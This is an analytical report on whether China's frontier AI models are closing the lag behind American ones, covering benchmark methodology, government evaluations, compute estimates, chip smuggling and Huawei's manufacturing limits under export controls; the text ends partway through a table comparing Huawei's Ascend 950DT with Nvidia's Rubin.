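# The US-China Lead in Advanced AI: Whether It Closes Without a War, and What Export Controls Do to It

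## What a lead in AI consists of and how it is measured

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's strongest general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate computers for users. American developers have been ahead for as long as good comparisons have existed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Since 2022 the US government has tried to protect the lead with export controls, which require a licence to supply advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

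People disagree about whether the lead will last until AI becomes far more powerful, and about how much the controls contribute to it. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people measure different things and call all of them "the gap".

### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a network of numerical values, called weights, that turns an input into an output. The weights are set through training rather than by people writing rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual steps. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens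 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers prepare the resulting "base model" for use by training it further on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

After that the company runs the model for its users, a stage called inference. Many recent models "reason" by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power per question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing during inference, while earlier ones came mostly from bigger models and more data. A shortage of chips therefore limits the experiments a developer can try, the size of its training runs and the number of customers it can serve.

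Most people in the field rank computing power, or compute, as the most important ingredient of a lead in AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, says access to chips matters most. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with Chinese firms and argues that export controls have worked, but the head of a prominent Chinese rival has said much the same. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money (cited in Ostrovsky 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

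The other inputs favour America less. China has generated more energy than the United States since 2010. It also produces far more of the top AI researchers, judging by authorship at NeurIPS, a leading conference. Many of them work in the United States, though Ostrovsky notes that the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Methods spread easily because researchers publish them and because a follower can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is cheap, but it requires a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself put a follower ahead of the leader.

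The main American developers, with their model names in parentheses, are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Muse). Their Chinese counterparts are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most of them want, and Huawei is its largest Chinese competitor. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while American companies keep their best models on their own servers.

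The United States and China may have different goals in AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese officials care less about building human-level AI than about efficient models, wide adoption and robots. A country could lead in adoption and still trail in the ability of its best models. Arguments about export controls and superintelligence mostly concern the ability of the best models, so that lead needs careful measurement.

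### Months, points and chips

The lag, or lead time, is the time between one country reaching a level of ability and the other reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between their best models on a single date, measured in test points. The compute ratio is one country's processing power divided by the other's. All three can be correct and still seem to contradict each other.

For example, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many tests. Claude Fable 5, the best American model available that day, scores 162.5, so the capability gap is about 5 points. The lag is the time since an American model first passed Kimi K3's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did so on 5 March, with a score of 158.6, which makes the lag 4.4 months. A straight line fitted through the American frontier reaches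 157.3 around 10 February, which makes the lag just over five months. The scores are also uncertain, and the 90% intervals for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 overlap slightly.

Both of those lags look backwards. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's analysis written the day after the Kimi K3 launch, estimates both kinds. Using a preliminary and lower score for Kimi K3, scaling01 put the backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking lag was 11 months, measured from the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the date when the Chinese trend line would match it. The second number deserves less trust because it is a forecast and rests on a score for Mythos that outsiders had to estimate. Articles that report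 a lag of five months and articles that report eleven may still be describing the same analyst's view of the race.

Turning months into points requires only the speed of progress:

gap in points = points gained per year × lag in months ÷ 12

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If progress became three times as fast, a seven-month lag would be a gap of 24.5 points, and an 8-point gap would be a lag of little more than two months.

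| Speed of progress | A 7-month lag equals | An 8-point gap equals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (models without reasoning) | 3.5 points | 16 months |
| 14 points a year (since September 2024) | 8.2 points | 6.9 months |
| 42 points a year (three times as fast) | 24.5 points | 2.3 months |

Whether the lag in months or the gap in points stays fixed when AI progress speeds up depends on when the follower speeds up. Suppose the pace of American progress triples, and the Chinese pace triples seven months later because Chinese developers must reach the same level before their progress accelerates too. The lag in months then stays the same, while the gap in points triples. If both countries instead speed up on the same day, perhaps because Chinese developers copy American advances as they appear, the gap in points stays the same and the lag shrinks. Forecasters who start from "seven months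 behind" have to assume one of these cases, and often don't say which.

According to Epoch AI, the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, so a 2023 rate for converting score gaps into time would have been inaccurate in 2025.

The formula is also only a rule of thumb. By Epoch AI's count, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, the formula would give a lag of nearly seven months for an 8-point gap. The frontier rises in jumps as new models are released, so a lag measured from release dates can differ widely from one calculated at a steady rate.

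Relying on the percentage score from a single test is a more serious mistake. The AI Index, an annual survey with data up to 2024, found that the American lead in model quality had disappeared, according to Scientific American. In 2023 the leading Chinese models had been nearly 20 percentage points behind on one standard test. But on the ECI, the best American model at the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1, was still about 9.5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.

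The shape of test scores may be part of the explanation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, represents scores as an S-shaped curve, on which a test separates models well while it is moderately hard for them and hardly at all once it is easy. On such a curve, two models one unit of ability apart score 62% and 38% when the test's difficulty is midway between them. If both improve by three units, they score 97% and 92%. The gap in their scores shrinks from 24 points to 5, although the gap in their abilities is unchanged. The ECI avoids this problem by adding harder tests as old ones become too easy, but it assumes that one number can capture ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do so fully. Claude models, for instance, do better at programming than their overall score predicts and worse on a test that involves images.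 So two countries can be level in one skill even if one is months ahead overall.

Release dates also distort the lag. scaling01 points out that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do, release dates understate the American lead.

Compute ratios are the hardest of the three measures to interpret. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that America has five times China's compute but expects China to be only three to six months behind, because it thinks ability depends on how much compute a single project can gather. Google, which probably has more chips than any other company, holds about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled its chips better than America does, it could catch up despite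 having fewer.

That is a fair account of how China might close the gap, but it does less to explain why the gap is already so small, since on those figures OpenAI has at least five times as much as DeepSeek, and Google has fifteen times as much. Chan attributes the short lag to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation.

Test scores also don't measure the advantage of having more chips. If two countries have equally capable models, the one with five times the compute can run roughly five times as many copies, or serve them faster.

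### Where the lag could go

The lag may close, hold steady or grow. Convergence means that it shrinks towards zero, until Chinese models match new American ones almost as soon as they are released. Near-parity means that it settles at a steady figure below a year, so China keeps reaching the same capabilities, but late. In the third case the lag grows, as it might if the American advantage in chips compounds.

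China's lag can shrink in months while the gap grows in points. Suppose the pace of progress triples while the lag falls from seven months to four. The gap would then widen from 8 points to 14.

Such a speed-up could plausibly come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The end point, which some fear and others hope for, is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The essay series Situational Awareness asserts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. If that is right, a lead of months at the critical moment could let one country dominate. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which two or more rival powers hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the others.

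Projecting the lag "absent war" means assuming that the United States and China do not fight, but that export controls, smuggling, espionage and copying all continue. This excludes an invasion or blockade of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a preventive attack on a rival's data centres. Either could destroy so much compute that peacetime trends would stop being informative.

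Even in peacetime, whether the lead closes may depend on when superintelligence arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan that some observers call "fast follow". Under this plan, China works to match American chip production, which it expects to take about ten years, and meanwhile uses smuggling and stolen technology to keep its models within one or two years of American ones. The lag on the ECI is shorter than that, which suggests that the plan, if China is following it, has gone better than intended so far. If superintelligence comes within the decade, American firms will still have far more chips. If it takes fifteen years, China may have its own chip industry by then, and export controls may have sped up its development. Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but could speed up Chinese chipmaking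 in the longer term. Two people who agree on every present measurement can therefore still disagree about how the lag will change, if one expects superintelligence in 2028 and the other in 2045.

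## Test results: how far Chinese models trail American ones

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. Other comparisons from 2026 put the lag at between six weeks and eight months. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gives an American lead of only 2.7 percentage points. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests and different ways of counting the months.

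### How the ECI turns scores into months

Few models have taken all the same tests, and a score of 60% means little unless we know how hard the test was. Epoch AI deals with this through item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. As scaling01 explains, every test gets two numbers. The difficulty is the ability at which a model would score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise as ability increases. The prediction for any model on any test is then:

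predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. A model can therefore get an ECI score without taking every test. The fitting also determines how much each test counts, although people still choose which tests to include.

Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model available and finding how long ago the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averages seven months over all the days measured, and ranges from four to 14 months. The newest models in the calculation date from December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old.

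The maximum lag of 14 months runs from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched it. But American progress was slow in that period, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since. The capability gap was small despite the very long lag. By Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V2, the best Chinese model of May 2024, was 3 points behind the best American model then available.

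Epoch AI's minimum gap of four months probably comes from comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1-preview. R1, DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, was released in January 2025, four months after o1-preview and five weeks after the full o1. It was better than o1-preview but worse than o1. Counting from o1 would have given a gap of five weeks from the same scores.

A similar choice explains why Epoch AI's lag for open-weight models, four months since January 2026, is shorter than its lag for Chinese models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. For the open-weight figure, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI replaced this generous standard with a requirement that the open-weight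 model's central score be higher, the lag rose to six months.

### Kimi K3 in the rankings

Kimi K3 brought Chinese developers closer to claiming parity than any earlier model had. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the ranking site Arena at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

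Artificial Analysis, a company that combines about ten tests into an "Intelligence Index", ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On that index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, based on when American models had reached similar scores. A fitted trend gave a lag of just under three months, and if it continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027.

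Kimi K3 did much worse on the ECI. Seven American models scored higher than it on the day it came out, the lag was four to five months, and scaling01's trend lines for the two countries never crossed. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) and of short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Of Moonshot's own 35 tests, 24 concerned agents or images, and none covered long documents, cyberattacks, biology or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tried Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In the same week, then, the same Chinese model was level with or ahead of American ones in web design, roughly level in some kinds of programming and more than half a year behind in mathematics.

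By September, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI, Google and Meta had models in between.

Some of the 18-point gap in November comes from new American models and some from a change in Artificial Analysis's method. Artificial Analysis lists version 4.3 of its index as including a test called AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests. The published totals don't allow anyone to separate the two effects, so the change from third place in July to an 18-point gap in November shouldn't be read as a trend. The November standings do make it harder to believe the projection that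 Chinese models will overtake American ones in 2027, which rested on a few months of fast Chinese progress.

### Government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models, running the open-weight ones on its own servers, and combines the results by a method close to Epoch AI's. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls, so one might suspect it of favouring a particular answer. The lags it finds are close to those implied by Epoch AI's scores, which makes a serious bias less likely, although the two organisations use some of the same public tests.

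CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. On the ECI, the first American model to score higher than V4 Pro was GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. But Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, had come out four days before V4 Pro with a higher ECI score, so the eight-month estimate describes DeepSeek's position better than China's.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a stronger model released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. The lag is just under seven months on the ECI. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, which would have put it at most two months behind. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, an older model than either, on an unpublished programming test that CAISI had built.

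The lag is somewhat shorter in cyber ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. This is the best evidence in the government tests that the gap is closing, though it covers one skill and the two ranges overlap.

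A model that trails by a few months can still fail at attacks that the leading models complete. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets in turning each flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

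The second test is a simulated company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. The attack has 32 steps. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two most reliable models did so in six and seven out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so these are not success rates against a real company. UK AISI and CAISI also ran fewer tests on Kimi K3 than on other models, and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

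### Why 2.7 points and seven months can both be right

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and three American models, in per cent, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
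| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (translating programs, non-public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June 2026, trails Mythos Preview, an American model released ten weeks earlier, by 1.5 points in graduate-level science and by 38 points in translating programs from one programming language to another. It is slightly ahead in school mathematics, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Someone could report any of these results as "the gap" between the two models.

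A large part of the variation arises because score gaps shrink as a test becomes easy, and the ECI's formula shows by how much. For two models of similar ability that both score around p on a test, the gap in their scores is roughly:

gap in scores = slope × gap in ability × p × (1 − p)

The last part, p × (1 − p), is 0.25 when the models score around 50% and less than 0.05 when they score around 95%. A gap in ability that produces a difference of 14 percentage points on a test where both models score around 50% will therefore produce only about 2.7 points on an equally steep test where both score around 95%. Seven months of progress can add 2.7 points on one test and several times as much on another, so nobody can convert percentage points into months without knowing where on the curve the models are.

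Easy tests explain only part of why the gap varies. We can remove their effect by comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified, but five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to be further behind on PortBench, even though both tests measure programming.

### Public tests and unreleased models

One possible reason is that SWE-Bench Verified is public and PortBench isn't. A developer can prepare a model for a public test, which raises its score more than its ability. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers focus more on the public ones. If so, Epoch's estimates of the lag are too short. Distillation from American models could also raise a Chinese model's score more than its ability.

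CAISI's results support this only in part. Mythos Preview's advantage over GLM-5.2 is also larger on PortBench, the private test, but Opus 4.8's odds of success are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. If coaching explained everything, all three American models should lead by more on PortBench, unless Anthropic had coached Opus 4.8 just as hard. That is plausible. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes subtle tuning to benchmarks as standard across the industry and says many companies buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. It considers Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 real but the model narrower than its American rivals. I would put more weight on this narrowness, since a narrow model can earn honest scores on popular tests and still do less well elsewhere.

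The other large omission is the models that American companies haven't released. To allow for them, we need the lag between the dates when developers finished their models, rather than the dates when they released them:

lag in completion = lag in release + American delay − Chinese delay

If both countries' developers wait equally long between finishing a model and releasing it, the delays cancel out. scaling01 thinks American companies test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the lag. Z.ai reportedly delayed releases in late 2026 for lack of chips, which may have had the opposite effect.

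Claude Mythos Preview is the only model for which outsiders know something about when its developer's staff had access. Anthropic's staff already had a version of it on 24 February 2026. On that date, the best public American model, GPT-5.3 Codex, was 8 ECI points ahead of the best Chinese one, Kimi K2.5. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. If the February version was already that good, which is uncertain, the real gap was almost 13 points.

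Yet counting Mythos from February hardly changes the backward-looking lag, which measures the age of the American models that China has already matched. Kimi K3 would be 4.7 months behind instead of 4.4, because GPT-5.4 Pro passed Kimi K3's score only nine days after Anthropic's staff gained access to Mythos. A hidden American model much better than anything public therefore has little effect on this lag, but it greatly increases the present gap and the time China will need to close it. Most published lags are backward-looking, so they can look stable or short even as an unreleased model widens the present gap. Nobody outside the companies can say how often this happens, and the same uncertainty applies to unreleased Chinese models.

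### Whether the lag has shrunk since 2023

Epoch AI's seven-month average doesn't show the order of events. The table below lists in order the Chinese models that set national records, using scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. The lower figure for the lag counts from the first American model to score higher than the Chinese one, and the upper figure counts from the last American record the Chinese model had beaten. The final column compares each Chinese model with the best American model available when it was released.

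| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | Lag in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | 3.0–4.2 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.5–6.2 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1–4.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3–3.8 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5–8.0 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 | 6.9 |
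| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6–6.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 | 5.2 |

The lag fell from over a year to a few months during 2024. Even then the capability gap was growing, because OpenAI's reasoning models had just raised the American frontier. DeepSeek-R1 closed most of that gap in January 2025. No Chinese model since has had a shorter lag than R1, counting from the release of the first American model to score higher.

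Measuring the lag on release days also shows China at its best, because the lag then grows by a day every day until the next Chinese record. The day before Kimi K3's release, the best Chinese model was seven months behind the first American model to beat it. An average over all days is fairer. Counted from the first American model to score higher, the average lag was 4.9 months in 2025 and 6.3 months from January to August 2026. Counted from the last American record beaten, it was 6.9 months in 2025 and 7.5 months in the same part of 2026. Epoch AI's separate estimate for open-weight models also rose, from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

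I don't think this proves that the lag is growing. The averages depend on a handful of releases, and moving the start date slightly can reverse the trend. From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, the Chinese record rose by nearly 16 points a year, faster than the American rate of 14. Measured from DeepSeek-R1, released less than four weeks after V3, the Chinese record rose by only 12 points a year.

The newest figures don't show the gap closing either. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The same article suggests that tighter rules on chips and copying could widen the gap to nine months, but it gives no calculation, so that number is a guess. Cyber ability may be an exception, if UK AISI's ranges are right. On broad tests, China is near parity with the United States but still behind. Its lag shrank during 2024 and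 has since varied between about one and eight months, depending on the date and how it is measured.

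## Chip counts: how much computing power each country has

By the newest estimate, 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, roughly seven times China's share of about 10%. The ratio may well grow, because Huawei, China's biggest maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But no government or company publishes a full count, and the estimates for China could easily be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

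### How analysts count chips

AI chips differ so much in power that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI compares how many 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second with the H100's figure:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

This unit leaves out memory, software and the connections between chips. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as 0.15 of an H100, so the 1.5 million that Chinese companies bought come to 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 reads memory very quickly, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part estimate in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes it as arguably better than the H100 at running models for users.

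The simplest way to estimate the world's total computing power is to add up chip sales. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news coverage. Sales give a fairly good count of existing chips, but they don't show where the chips went or whether they have been switched on. The figures of 72% and 10% come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* project, which divides the total by country using customs records and estimates of Chinese production.

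Other researchers survey data centres. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China had 15%. Such surveys miss whatever owners don't disclose. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

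Satellite images can help estimate the computing power of the largest sites. Epoch AI used them to estimate the power supply of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia from its cooling equipment, then calculated how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page gives 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The method requires a guess about which chips are inside. Epoch AI assumes they are Huawei's own, but the latest Nvidia chips would provide more computing power from the same electricity.

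ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power in two ways. One analyst counted the chips China could have acquired, and another, working separately, estimated how many it would need to train and run its models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Their agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten, which is much less precise than its formal 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

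### China's share of the stock

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, close to what Pilz and colleagues found. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of China's share is 10%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners and measures in electrical power, puts it at 11%. These estimates don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%, because a survey of known supercomputers and a count of imported chips measure different things.

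ChinaTalk's count of acquired chips, from April 2026, shows what the total consists of:

| Source of China's compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

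Epoch AI's world total at the time was about 20 million, so China had access to 14% of it. Without the rented chips, which are in other countries, China had 1.8 million, or 9%. Counting the rented chips therefore raises China's share by about five percentage points, which is also the difference between the published figures of 10% and 15%.

A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that claimed 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). The figure doesn't settle much, because it would equal 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official meant 16-bit calculations and half as many if he meant 8-bit ones.

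### Spending on new chips

The existing stock matters less each year because the industry is growing so fast. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the leading chip designers combined sold in the previous four years. China could hold 10% of the old stock and still end up with a much smaller share of the total if it gets few of the new chips.

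American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. In April 2026, Chan reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned $650 billion of capital spending for the year, an average of over $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and computers for other purposes, so it only roughly indicates how much companies spend on AI chips.

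The AI Futures Project found that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on chips as American companies in 2025, and estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If American companies paid the price that would apply without controls, they bought more than six times as much compute (4 × 1.6). Chinese developers also have less income to spend. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

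### How China makes its own AI chips

Chinese-made chips took 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, Chan says, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the market.

An AI chip consists of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with memory beside them. Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor, the 910C, had two of about 665. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's most advanced chipmaker, reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, which Huawei obtained through a front company. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

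SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them and export rules keep them out of China. It uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints a layer in several passes, which is slower, costs more and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest chip, fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage until at least 2030.

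Smaller dies suit a manufacturer whose process produces many defects. If defects are spread evenly over the silicon, the share of working dies, or yield, falls exponentially as the dies get larger:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies made the same way would. At the same defect rate, 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, and so would 35% of dies the size of the 950's. Huawei could therefore get about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer (the disc from which manufacturers cut the dies) by shrinking the dies. The 70% is an assumption, so the real shares may be quite different.

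Chan thinks Huawei's main bottleneck is the manufacture of advanced logic dies, while Epoch AI thinks it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the chip. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of those went to Huawei, they would yield tens of millions of dies a year. Chan cites a Nikkei report of a rise from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers *a year*, but this is so far below the SemiAnalysis estimate that Nikkei may have meant wafers a month.

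Huawei's decision to sell the Ascend 950 in two versions suggests that memory is the tighter limit. The 950DT has fast memory, but the 950PR probably uses a slower kind that Chinese factories can supply in quantity. Huawei markets the 950PR for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory speed. A company with plenty of HBM would have less reason to split its product this way.

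Huawei has so far relied mostly on foreign HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, about 510,000 with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 750,000 with the slower memory and only 240,000 with Chinese HBM. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is expanding fast. In Epoch AI's model, the number of wafers it devotes to HBM rises from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

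Software is the last obstacle. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a mature system that is years ahead of Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

This may improve, since Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to find and fix the problems. Meituan, a Chinese internet company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told the American broadcaster VOA that he expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at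 close to Western performance.

### The Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin

The 950DT is due in the last quarter of 2026, and systems built on Rubin in the second half of that year. The processing and memory figures below come from Tom's Hardware, and the figures for the links between chips come from Epoch AI.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit processing, in petaflops | 2 | 35 | 17.5 times |
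| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19–22 TB/s | about 5 times |
| Link to other chips, each way | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 times |

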